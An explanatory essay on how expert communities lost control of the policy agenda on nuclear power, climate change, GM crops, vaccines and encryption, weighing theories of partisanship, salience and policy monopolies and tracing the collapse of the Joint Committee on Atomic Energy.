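# How expert communities lost control of technical issues once they became partisan

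## Five technical issues and what it means for experts to control them

Nuclear power, climate change, genetically modified (GM) crops, vaccines and encryption are technical subjects on which governments depend on specialists. On each subject, specialists once largely controlled which questions governments took up and which answers governments considered, but they have since lost that control to very different degrees. A common explanation is that experts lose control when an issue becomes partisan, meaning that party leaders or voters divide over it along party lines. This fits some of the five better than others. Public attention and party conflict did not always come at the same time, and some experts still influenced decisions after losing control of the agenda.

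Nuclear power in the United States began under the tightest control of the five. From 1946, a five-member Atomic Energy Commission oversaw all military and civilian uses of atomic energy, and an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers of Congress, oversaw the Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether the Joint Committee could be a model for overseeing intelligence, describes the arrangement. By law, every bill on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, which also held secret data that other committees could not see. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but learned how many atomic weapons the country had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Few other members of Congress knew or cared much about the subject, and the House and Senate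 received one finished proposal instead of several competing ones. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it, even against the administration's wishes.

The committee's members were legislators, united more by a commitment to developing nuclear power than by scientific training. So expert control in this case meant control by an alliance of scientists, engineers, officials and a few specialised politicians who agreed on that goal.

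Nothing like it exists today. Congress replaced the Commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now licenses reactors, several congressional committees share oversight, and state governments, courts, electricity companies and environmental groups can all help or hinder a plant. Engineers' safety analysis still counts for a lot in licensing, but engineers no longer decide which issues are debated.

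### Who the experts are and what they can lose

An *expert community* is the people with recognised specialist knowledge of a technical subject, together with the bodies that speak for them, such as academies and professional societies. Political scientists use a related term, epistemic community, which some define more strictly than others. *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of policy on self-poisoning in Sri Lanka, applies it to professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, adds a common policy goal that the members derive from what they know. *What is the role of epistemic communities in shaping local environmental policy?*, a study of the Japanese city of Fukuoka, requires members to share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests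 of valid knowledge and a policy aim.

The policy aim is troublesome because climate scientists, for example, can share tests for judging a temperature record and still disagree about a carbon tax. A *specialist faction* is a group of experts within a field who share a policy position and compete with other experts to be heard. Unless we distinguish a faction from its field, the defeat of one faction looks like the defeat of expertise. The specialists who lost most when the Joint Committee fell were those who wanted to build reactors quickly, and some of their critics were also physicists and engineers.

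*Agenda-setting power* is the ability to decide which questions governments take up and which options they consider. *Expert influence* is the effect of experts' advice on decisions, and experts can keep it after they lose agenda-setting power.

American vaccine policy is a current example. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts created in 1964, recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members in 2025 and chose replacements. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked 13 of the appointees, and by early October the panel had not met again (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, Reuters).

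When experts lose control of an agenda, questions can go unresolved. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from the Infectious Diseases Society of America's news service, IDSA Reporter, covers a 2026 conference where former CDC director Rochelle Walensky listed some of these questions. They include whether to give an extra measles dose during the current outbreak and what new advice to give on seasonal respiratory vaccines, which the CDC had not discussed since 2024.

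Experts still affect decisions, even though they can no longer propose federal policy. Medical societies publish their own recommendations, although Jason Goldman of the American College of Physicians called this "a Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace the panel. The societies also brought the lawsuit in which a judge set aside votes by Kennedy's panel and blocked a cut to the list of routine childhood vaccines. The administration chose not to appeal those parts of the order.

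Public trust, meaning whether people believe what experts tell them, is a separate matter. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) that the American public generally has a positive attitude to scientists even when particular issues become controversial. People can also know the expert view without adopting it. The report describes a 2012 survey in which half the respondents judged the statement that humans developed from earlier species, and 48 percent called it true. The other half judged the same statement with the words "According to the theory of evolution" in front, and 74 percent called it true. The 26-point gap suggests that some people know what scientists conclude but don't agree, so explaining the science to them again would probably change little.

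Trust in scientists is partly tied to politics. The 2018 paper *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* describes American views of scientists as increasingly divided, with conservatives generally more sceptical, especially of scientists who study certain environmental and health impacts.

### Attention with and without party conflict

*Salience* is how much attention the public, the media and politicians give an issue. A *partisan issue* divides party leaders or voters along party lines. A *cross-cutting issue* divides people within each party more than it divides the parties from each other.

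In the autumn of 1945, atomic energy was a highly salient issue that largely cut across party lines. On 6 September, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Democratic senator Brien McMahon and the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg each introduced a measure on it. The main quarrel, over military control, divided the Democrats. Two of them, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, sponsored a War Department bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. McMahon sought Vandenberg's support for a special Senate committee, then fended off an attempt by the May-Johnson camp to take its chair. Party advantage played some part, since President Truman's allies in the House preferred to keep the subject in committees that Democrats ran.

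Climate change in the United States today is salient and partisan. Neither follows from the technology itself. The National Academies point out that climate change is controversial in the United States but not in Europe, while the reverse is true of GM food. GM crops drew intense attention in Europe, but official positions there split more sharply between national governments than between left and right.

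Encryption cuts across party lines in the United States. Democrats and Republicans have jointly sponsored bills to give police access to encrypted messages, and other members of both parties have worked together to oppose them.

### The institutions

Committees do most of the detailed work of the US Congress. There are more than 200 committees and subcommittees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025), and they gather information, compare proposals and select the bills that go to the full House or Senate. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, a guide to the House's rules, distinguishes legislative jurisdiction, the authority to receive bills and send them on, from oversight jurisdiction, the authority to review a subject through hearings and investigations. A committee can therefore investigate a subject without having power over the bills. In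 1974, for example, the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy while the Joint Committee still handled the legislation.

At a hearing, committee members question witnesses. Most hearings are open to the public, according to the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ*. Senate committees also hold hearings on the President's nominees. Committees choose their witnesses, so experts usually appear by invitation, and a hostile chair can invite different experts.

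Independent agencies give the President less control over some decisions. A board runs each one, and for decades the law let the President remove board members only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. The President can now likely dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The ruling probably applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It doesn't affect the heads of the CDC or the Environmental Protection Agency, whom the President could always dismiss.

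Expert advisory committees bring outsiders into agencies. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 of them in fiscal year 2023, of which 264 advised the health department. Under the 1972 Act, their membership must be fairly balanced and their meetings generally open. Officials make the final decision, so most committees can only influence it. The vaccine panel had more power, because since 1993 it has also determined which vaccines a federal programme for children covers. The judge found that Kennedy had broken the balance rule in choosing the panel's new members.

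In the European Union, by contrast, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk of a GM crop, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. Officials from the 27 member states then vote on the draft. To approve or reject it, they need a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of the states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If neither side gets that majority, even on appeal, the decision returns to the Commission. Governments can therefore leave a scientific opinion unused for years without disputing it.

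### What the experts say, and how anyone knows

According to the National Academies, scientists largely agree that humans are causing climate change and that vaccines are beneficial, but public debate often misstates this agreement. The Academies list the balance of risks and benefits from nuclear power among controversies that involve real scientific uncertainty. The five issues also differ in how an outsider can find out what most experts think.

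Of the five issues, climate change has the most formal procedure for expert assessment. Every few years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, brings together hundreds of scientists to assess the published research. In 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Scientists still disagree about the merits of carbon capture and of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Much of the political fight is over who should pay to cut emissions and how much people alive today owe later generations, and better measurements would not settle either question.

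Medical experts overwhelmingly hold that the benefits of the standard childhood vaccines far exceed the harms. They draw on clinical trials, monitoring after approval and panels such as the American one, where working groups review the evidence and the full committee votes in public. The panel considers equity, acceptability and the use of resources as well as benefits and harms, so its procedure includes some value judgments. The dispute over whether schools may require vaccination is mostly about liberty and obligation, though false beliefs about safety contribute to it.

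Most experts on GM crops hold that the foods now on sale are as safe to eat as their conventional counterparts. Regulators assess crops one by one, and scientific academies review the whole literature. A 2016 review by the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM and conventional foods differ in their risk to human health. Some factual questions about farming remain open, such as the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds. Opponents also object to corporate control of seed and to what they see as unnatural food. The nickname "frankenfood" implies that the food is both unnatural and dangerous.

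Experts agree more about specific technical questions in nuclear power than about whether to build more of it. A United Nations scientific committee assesses the effects of radiation, and engineers estimate the chance of an accident at a given plant. No comparable body judges whether a country should build more plants. That decision depends on costs, which economists dispute, and on how to weigh a rare disaster or long-lived waste against the steady harm from burning coal. Engineers have no special standing on how to weigh those harms, because that is a question of values.

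Cryptographers test an encryption method by publishing it and letting rivals attack it, and their confidence grows as the attacks fail. The policy dispute is whether companies should have to keep a way for police to read encrypted messages. Leading academic cryptographers have argued in joint papers and open letters that nobody knows how to build such access without also creating an opening for criminals and foreign spies. A list of signatures is weaker evidence of majority expert opinion than a formal assessment, partly because experts inside police and intelligence agencies are less free to publish. Even if everyone accepted the technical point, people could still disagree about how much security to give up to help police gather evidence.

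### Separating cause from coincidence

Much of the research on these controversies consists of histories and case studies. The National Academies complain that the advice drawn from it often lacks rigorous testing and that studies tend to cover one dispute in one place and period. The end of the Joint Committee shows why this is a problem. Within a few years, worry about reactor safety grew, critics attacked the Atomic Energy Commission for promoting the industry it regulated, the committee's own members disagreed about its mission, the House reorganised its committees, and a Democratic majority voted to strip the committee of its power. A historian can put these events in order and establish what the participants thought they were doing, but cannot test whether the committee would have kept its power without the Democratic majority.

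Records of hearings, bills and votes cover many issues over decades, so researchers can use them to check whether attention usually rises before the parties move apart or did so only in a memorable case. These records describe politicians, though, and contain little about voters. Surveys can show when voters divided, but unless researchers interview the same people again, they can't tell whether Democrats and Republicans changed their minds or people changed parties to suit the views they already had.

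Experiments test cause directly because researchers randomly assign who receives which message. The National Academies describe one in which people who had never heard of carbon capture formed opinions from uninformative arguments for or against it, and the effect persisted after they read carefully balanced material. This is good evidence that the first message can matter, but poor evidence about a public that has heard about an issue for twenty years from politicians it already likes or dislikes.

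Timing is the hardest test of the partisan explanation. Even if experiments confirm that voters follow party cues (signals of where their party stands), party conflict could not have caused experts to lose control of an issue if they had already lost it when the parties divided.

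## Theories of how experts gain and lose control

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute expert control to elected politicians' limited attention. Congress as a whole can debate only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves thousands of others to small communities of specialists, who work on them in parallel and mostly out of public view.

Committees get their authority in a similar way. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* summarises a model by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel in which some legislators master a subject because the chamber rewards them with control over it. In the model, this control is conditional from the start, because the chamber lets them keep it only as long as their proposals don't stray too far from what most members want.

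Politicians may also have a less flattering reason to defer to experts, which is to avoid blame. Weaver argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about escaping blame than about claiming credit, and one way to escape blame is to hand a decision to someone else. Politicians would gladly hand over decisions such as how much risk from a reactor or a vaccine is tolerable. By the same logic, they should take these decisions back once voters start to blame them for deferring to experts.

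### Losers widen the conflict

The oldest theory of how insiders lose control comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. His *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) starts from the observation that the outcome of a fight depends on who takes part. If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the balance changes whatever Harry does. The winning side therefore wants to keep the dispute private, while the losing side wants to bring in more people, often by appealing to the government.

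The loser of a technical dispute may well be an expert. An engineer who loses an argument inside an agency can accept defeat or take the dispute to a newspaper, a senator or a court. None of them will judge it as engineers do, so the argument changes along with the balance of power between the two sides. Slow and complicated procedures help the loser because, as Schattschneider pointed out against the common opinion of the time, delay creates opportunities for agitation.

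He also called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Engineers will decide how thick a reactor's containment wall should be, but they are only a few among many people with a say when the question is whether to have reactors at all.

In this theory, attention adds participants to a dispute, while party conflict changes what the dispute is about. A more intense conflict displaces weaker ones, and people on each side set aside their smaller disagreements, so a technical dispute can be absorbed into a larger one that has little to do with it. *Structure of Policy Conflict*, a 2006 study that used interviews with Washington lobbyists, gives some idea of how much detail can get lost. It found communities of professionals with deep, shared knowledge of their subjects, yet the conflicts between them followed extremely simple patterns.

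Schattschneider said his theory was a way of looking at politics that nobody could prove. It explains why losers try to widen a conflict but not why some succeed.

### Policy monopolies, images and venues

Baumgartner and Jones describe a *policy monopoly* as a definable set of institutions responsible for an issue, together with a powerful idea that supports those institutions. The idea belongs to the issue's *policy image*, the public's common understanding of it, which mixes facts with emotional appeals. While Americans associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical skill, outsiders saw little reason to interfere. Any complaints went to the specialists already in charge, who made small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat.

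A monopoly usually begins to collapse when the image of its subject changes. Opponents draw attention to a different side of the subject, such as its danger, though the underlying facts may hardly change. People who had thought themselves unqualified now feel entitled to act. For example, a senator who can't check a reactor design can still judge whether a town should have to live beside it. These newcomers work through their own *venues*, the institutions with authority to decide. Opponents who fail in Congress can try a court or a state government, a tactic usually called venue shopping, which Signé (2026) describes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Each success attracts more attention and makes the next one easier. Finally, the newcomers write new rules and create new bodies that remain after the public has lost interest.

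Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate the process with crime. In the late 1960s, press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers concede that they cannot tell which of the three kinds of attention was the primary cause.

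That is a real limitation, because a collapse is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Disasters don't reliably predict one either. Signé cites work by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who found that a disaster's effect on the agenda depends on circumstances such as whether the cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

Attention can also create a monopoly, as when public interest in atomic energy after Hiroshima led to the Joint Committee. Attention threatens experts when it is combined with a hostile image. Parties play only a small part in this theory, since monopolies can collapse whether or not Democrats and Republicans disagree.

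### Complexity and quiet politics

The political scientist William Gormley argued in 1986 that regulatory politics depends on an issue's technical complexity as well as its salience. Regulators and firms settle complex, obscure issues between themselves, which he called board room politics. On complex, prominent issues, politicians feel pressure to act but cannot do without specialists, which he called operating room politics. His other two types, hearing room and street-level politics, cover simpler issues.

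Earlier, Gormley (1983), in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, hypothesised that citizen groups would be effective on issues of low technical complexity. He distinguished these groups from officials who represent consumers, such as a state attorney general. On this view, complexity protects experts partly by keeping amateurs out. But how complex an issue looks depends on how people frame it. Encryption is very hard to understand as mathematics but quite easy to understand as a question about whether the police should be able to read messages.

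Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, studied how companies use obscurity. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), the final chapter of a book on the rules for corporate takeovers, concludes that business power falls as an issue's salience, or how much voters care about it, rises. When voters don't care about a subject, politicians gain little by learning about it, while managers already know it and have the money to lobby. *Quiet politics*, a 2011 review of the book, quotes a passage that names lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and reporters as the managers' main sources of power. Once voters do care, politicians can win votes by opposing the managers.

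Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe public fights that business insiders lost and won. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, its managers' pay became a scandal, and in 2013 Swiss voters approved limits on executive pay by 67.9 percent despite business opposition. German banks, by contrast, deliberately drew public attention to European rules on bank capital. They persuaded smaller firms and unions that the rules would restrict credit, and the European Union loosened the rules. Insiders can therefore win a public fight if they define the issue.

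Culpepper studied managers. Scientists usually have less money and a different kind of standing, but both groups depend on deference to expertise. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that populist parties attack that deference directly, which could weaken experts even on subjects few voters follow. Morgan and Ibsen define noisy politics as strong partisanship and ideological conflict, whereas the original theory was about how much voters care. Merging partisanship with voter attention makes it impossible to tell which one causes experts to lose control.

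### How people choose a side

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is a standard account of how people form opinions on subjects they know little about. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short teaching summary, outlines the process. The more closely people follow an issue, the more messages about it they receive and understand. They resist messages that conflict with their political outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When asked for an opinion, they construct an answer from whatever comes to mind, mostly what they have heard recently.

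People use party cues to judge whether a message fits their outlook. When leaders of both parties agree, few cues prompt people to resist the message, and the most attentive voters move furthest towards the shared position. Zaller's *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with an example from 1971, when President Nixon reversed his own policy and imposed wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised him. When party leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and attentive Republicans accept opposite messages and their opinions move apart.

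Most voters hear from scientists only through politicians and journalists. If one party stops repeating what scientists say, the scientists lose much of their audience among that party's voters, even if their evidence is as strong as before.

Two decades later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller stood by the core of the model but thought the book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. This makes the direction of influence harder to establish, since a politician who turns against a waste site may be following local residents.

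Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, bases his theory on individual incentives. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but that voter can lose the trust of friends and colleagues who regard it as the other side's opinion. People therefore have reason to accept evidence that supports their group and look for flaws in the rest. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. Better reasoning skills don't prevent it, since they also make people better at finding flaws. It applies only where an opinion has become a sign of group membership, which most scientific findings never do.

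Kahan's groups can be parties, or people who share a general outlook on, for example, social hierarchy or individual freedom. If party leaders settled their disagreement, Zaller's model implies that voters would come back together as they heard the new message. Kahan's theory gives more reason to expect the division to last, because the opinion would still mark who belongs to each group. Researchers have tested both mechanisms in experiments.

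### Four situations

The theories have different implications for experts depending on whether an issue has low or high salience and whether it is partisan. Gormley and Culpepper wrote mainly about attention, so the partisan columns extend their arguments beyond what they claimed.

| | Low salience, not partisan | Low salience, partisan | High salience, not partisan | High salience, partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
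| Schattschneider | Experts keep control while disputes stay private | The losing party has reason to publicise the dispute | Experts become one group of contestants among many | The party conflict pushes the experts' questions aside |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | The monopoly holds and policy changes slowly | The monopoly weakens if a party finds a friendly venue | A hostile image breaks the monopoly, and a favourable one can build it | The monopoly breaks, and control may change with elections |
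| Gormley, for complex issues | Specialists and firms decide | No separate prediction | Politicians step in but still need specialists | No separate prediction |
| Culpepper | Experts lead, often to the benefit of business | Experts still lead unless a party attacks expertise itself | Experts have to win the argument in public | Experts have to win in public while one side attacks their standing |
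| Zaller | Few people have an opinion | Only the most attentive voters divide | Voters follow experts if leaders of both parties do | Voters follow experts only if their own party does |
| Kahan | People defer to experts | People defer until they learn that the subject divides groups | People defer unless some other group identity is involved | People trust the experts who agree with their group |

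Prominent issues that are not partisan provide the best test of the common explanation that experts lose control because of party conflict. If that explanation is right, experts should keep control of these issues. Schattschneider, Baumgartner and Jones, and Culpepper expect them to lose it. Zaller and Kahan expect the public to keep believing experts on these issues, which is compatible with experts losing control, because they can lose the power to set the agenda while people still believe them.

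Partisan issues that few voters follow test whether party conflict alone is enough for experts to lose control. If a new administration can replace a field's advisers on such an issue, party conflict is sufficient.

### Whether the disputes were about science at all

These theories mostly assume that the disputed issues were technical to begin with. Daniel Hicks, a philosopher of science, and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, doubt this. Hicks's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* (2017) begins with a survey in which 88 percent of scientists but only 37 percent of the public said that GM foods were safe to eat. Hicks argues that such gaps reflect disagreements about values, markets and risk, with science only a proxy for them, whereas many scientists took the gaps as a sign that they needed to communicate better.

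Hicks served on the board of a food co-operative in Indiana where biologists and other members shared most of their environmentalist views but split over GM crops. In Hicks's account, the real division was between people who treat food as a commodity to produce cheaply for a world market and people who value it for cultural and ecological reasons, so a better safety test would not bring them together.

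Hicks contrasts two ways of thinking about vaccine risk. Public health officials add up harms across a population, so they would consider a policy well worthwhile if it prevented 5,000 cases of measles and caused 50 serious side effects. Parents want to know whether their own child is likely to be among the 50, which is hard to learn from large trials.

The climate example is less convincing. In 2003 and 2005 Steven McIntyre and Ross McKitrick criticised the statistics behind the "hockey stick", a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years that rises sharply near the end. Hicks argues that the critics mainly wanted to avoid false alarms, while the graph's defenders also worried about missing a real danger. He attributes this to different views of which mistake would harm society more. But Hicks infers the critics' views largely from McIntyre's career in mining and McKitrick's links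 to think tanks. Also, people can use a judgment about which mistake is worse to decide how much evidence to demand, but not to work out what past temperatures were.

According to Dotson's *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes*, Sarewitz makes the broader claim that more science usually makes a controversy worse, because decision-makers want certainty but research keeps uncovering new questions. Dotson adds that a debate confined to science leaves out other complaints. For example, some organic farmers lost their certification because pollen or seed from engineered crops reached their fields, and a food safety assessment does not cover that harm. If this is right, part of what looks like a loss of expert control is opponents finally getting to raise their own questions.

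Some people did attack the science itself. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented how tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to increase doubt about the harm from smoking, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. This is *manufactured doubt*, an organised effort to make a settled finding look uncertain to delay policy. The companies probably would not have spent money disputing these facts if the facts had made no difference to policy. Dotson accepts that these campaigns happened but objects to the idea that science is pure until business corrupts it.

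Both sides can agree that companies attacked the findings because they feared regulation. They disagree about what would happen if the factual dispute ended. If the scientific dispute is only a proxy for other disagreements, opponents should move on to another argument, but if doubt about the science was sustaining their opposition, that opposition should shrink. The ozone case fits poorly with Sarewitz's broad claim, since research helped governments agree in 1987 to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. However, that agreement did not require people to change how they ate or raised their children, and the chemical industry could sell substitutes.

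### Whether expert control is worth defending

An industry can use a policy monopoly to protect itself, an idea known as capture. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) reviews several versions of it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation because it keeps out competitors, and that voters rarely object because each pays only a little.

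Others thought that agencies were gradually captured by the industries they regulated. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, at first answered to farmers who wanted lower freight rates. Farmers then lost political power and the public lost interest, so the Commission turned to the railways for support. A 1920 law directed it to enforce minimum rates that would guarantee the industry's profits. An agency like this can easily look like a well-run expert body, since specialists run it and few people complain.

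Eisner and colleagues think capture is a much smaller threat in the health, safety and environmental regulation that spread after the late 1960s. The agencies responsible for it regulate many industries at once, and advocacy groups can sue them. The changes that weakened expert monopolies also made capture harder.

Experts can also be independent and wrong. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British physicists advised sheep farmers to keep their animals in pens and feed them straw, which the farmers thought absurd. According to Dotson, the physicists did not ask the farmers how water moved through their fields, did not measure the places where rain collected, and underestimated the contamination.

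The political scientist Hugo Heclo raised a more general objection in 1978. As Sánchez Querubín explains, Heclo saw a threat to democratic legitimacy in loose networks of academics, activists, funders and policy specialists who worked on issues before politicians or the public became involved. His complaint applies to campaigners as well as engineers, so breaking up a monopoly does not necessarily give the public more control.

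Defenders of delegation answer that elected politicians can still choose the goals. In a 1997 essay, the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, defended leaving interest rates to a central bank. He argued that politicians facing an election are badly placed to set them because the subject is technical and the costs of fighting inflation come well before the benefits. Vaccine schedules and nuclear waste storage have some of the same features.

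Defenders of expert control can also question whether voters gain when experts lose it. Culpepper, who welcomes public attention as a check on business, warns that it works only when people have access to the same news. If they don't, companies and party leaders may gain more than voters do.

The defence's weak point is its assumption that politicians can take back control when experts go wrong. They can do that only if they know what the experts are doing, and the Joint Committee kept its secret data from other committees.

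## Nuclear power: a closed group of decision-makers broken open

When Congress let private companies build and own reactors in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission to help the new industry grow and also to judge whether each plant was safe. The Commission was already making nuclear weapons. J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes that making weapons and promoting commercial reactors took most of the Atomic Energy Commission's attention and resources, leaving less for regulation.

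The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was just as keen to see reactors built. It controlled atomic energy bills and could hold up the Commission's decisions. From 1951, for example, the Commission had to submit to the committee any plan to exchange secret data with another country, then wait 30 days. If the House and Senate passed different versions of an atomic energy bill, committee members settled the differences among themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" about which policy matters the committee decided and which the Commission did.

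An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982) described how the two bodies made many basic decisions behind closed doors and then announced them. As a result, Congress never passed a law committing the country to nuclear power as its main future source of electricity, and the policy depended on a small group of people continuing to agree.

### Why critics had nowhere else to go

An early dispute near Detroit shows the obstacles objectors faced. In 1956 the Commission's own advisory committee of reactor specialists reported that it knew too little to be sure an experimental reactor planned there would be safe. The Commission withheld the report and issued a construction permit. Labour unions challenged the permit before the Commission and lost. An appeals court agreed with the unions, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in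 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The dispute led Congress in 1957 to require the Commission to publish its advisers' reports on individual reactors and to hold a public hearing on every application, whether or not anyone objected. Critics could now speak at the hearings, but the Commission's own boards ran them.

State governments could not help much either. Minnesota tried to set stricter limits than the Commission's on radioactive releases from a plant at Monticello, but in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that only the Commission could set such limits. In Congress, the only regular resistance came from the appropriations committees, which could cut the Commission's budget but not rewrite its safety rules.

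### The collapse, in order

The first lasting break came through the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress had not written with reactors in mind. In force from 1970, it required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Commission interpreted this duty narrowly. Its licensing boards could ignore environmental questions other than radiation unless somebody raised them, and could accept other agencies' standards on matters such as hot water discharges. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Maryland's Chesapeake Bay, sued, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Commission had to weigh the environmental costs itself at every stage. The Commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, and licensing slowed severely while the staff redid their reviews.

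The judges changed the list of questions that the Commission had to answer, which took away part of its power to set its own agenda. They took no position on whether the plant was safe and left engineering decisions to the engineers.

The dispute over emergency cooling was about the engineering itself. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and engineers could no longer assume that the building around one would contain a melted core, so the emergency system had to work. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped without reaching the simulated core.

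The Commission issued interim rules in 1971 and, when critics contested them, opened a public hearing that ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led much of the questioning through the physicist Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford, who had trained in economics. They had expected to face a united profession. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) records Ford's testimony in August 1972 that, at the Commission's laboratories in Tennessee and Idaho, they were "quite surprised to find the reactions of men there so close to ours". Some specialists in the field had doubts that the Commission's official position had hidden.

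In December 1973 the Commission adopted stricter requirements, including a lower maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel. Tests in a small working reactor in 1978 suggested that emergency cooling performed better than the official calculations had predicted. The critics seem to have been right about how little the Commission knew, but too pessimistic about the cooling equipment.

By then the Commission's double role as promoter and regulator was hard to defend. It had separated the two staffs on paper in 1961, moved them to different sites in 1963, and asked Congress for a full legal split in 1973. President Ford signed the law splitting the agency in October 1974. The split was only partly a punishment. The Senate Committee on Government Operations listed the bill's first purpose as consolidating scattered federal energy research, which had become urgent after the 1973 oil embargo,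 and its second as strengthening nuclear regulation. Most of the staff, 6,320 people, went to a new energy research agency, and 1,970 went to the new regulator, the NRC.

The Joint Committee lasted three years longer. It was already losing its hold on the executive branch in 1973, when the Commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the staff without its consent. Some of its members were displeased and others admired her for it. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills, and Congress abolished it in August. Under the law reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2258*, its records, including the secret files that had set it apart, went to whichever committees now covered each subject, with copies for each if several shared a subject.

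The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came after all of this. *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* (Lanouette, 1985) describes how pumps that helped cool the reactor stopped at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Backup pumps started automatically, but two closed valves blocked their water and the operators did not notice. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and shut off the emergency cooling pumps. About half the core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

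The hearings of 1972 and 1973 had focused on sudden breaks in large pipes and on whether the emergency system would work. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, and the emergency system worked until operators turned it off. Neither the Commission's engineers nor their critics had paid enough attention to that kind of accident.

### What Baumgartner and Jones counted

Individual events can make a collapse look more orderly than it was, so a year-by-year record is helpful. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) describe how they compiled one for nuclear power and seven other issues. They classified *New York Times* coverage and articles indexed in the *Readers' Guide*, a catalogue of American magazines, and recorded congressional hearings, the founding of interest groups, regulatory data and share prices.

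*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) found that magazine coverage of nuclear power was mostly favourable through the 1950s and turned mostly hostile between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, as the number of articles rose. Congressional hearings became more critical as the 1970s went on, and committees other than the Joint Committee held more and more of them. The spread of the issue to new committees therefore mostly followed the change in press coverage. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing and safety, reports that the time needed to license a plant also rose sharply in the 1970s.

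Big Think's *Going Nuclear* dates the first shift in how the media framed nuclear power to the 1970s and the lasting one to the Three Mile Island accident. Because the first shift came before the accident, the accident can't have been the original cause, although it may have made the change permanent.

It is less clear why the magazines changed. The tone of an article is a rough measure, and a hostile article may be reporting a dissenting physicist's views, so the counts can't separate the influence of the press from that of the scientists who talked to it. The counts do fit the theory that attention threatens insiders only when the subject's image is negative, since nuclear power's early publicity did insiders no harm.

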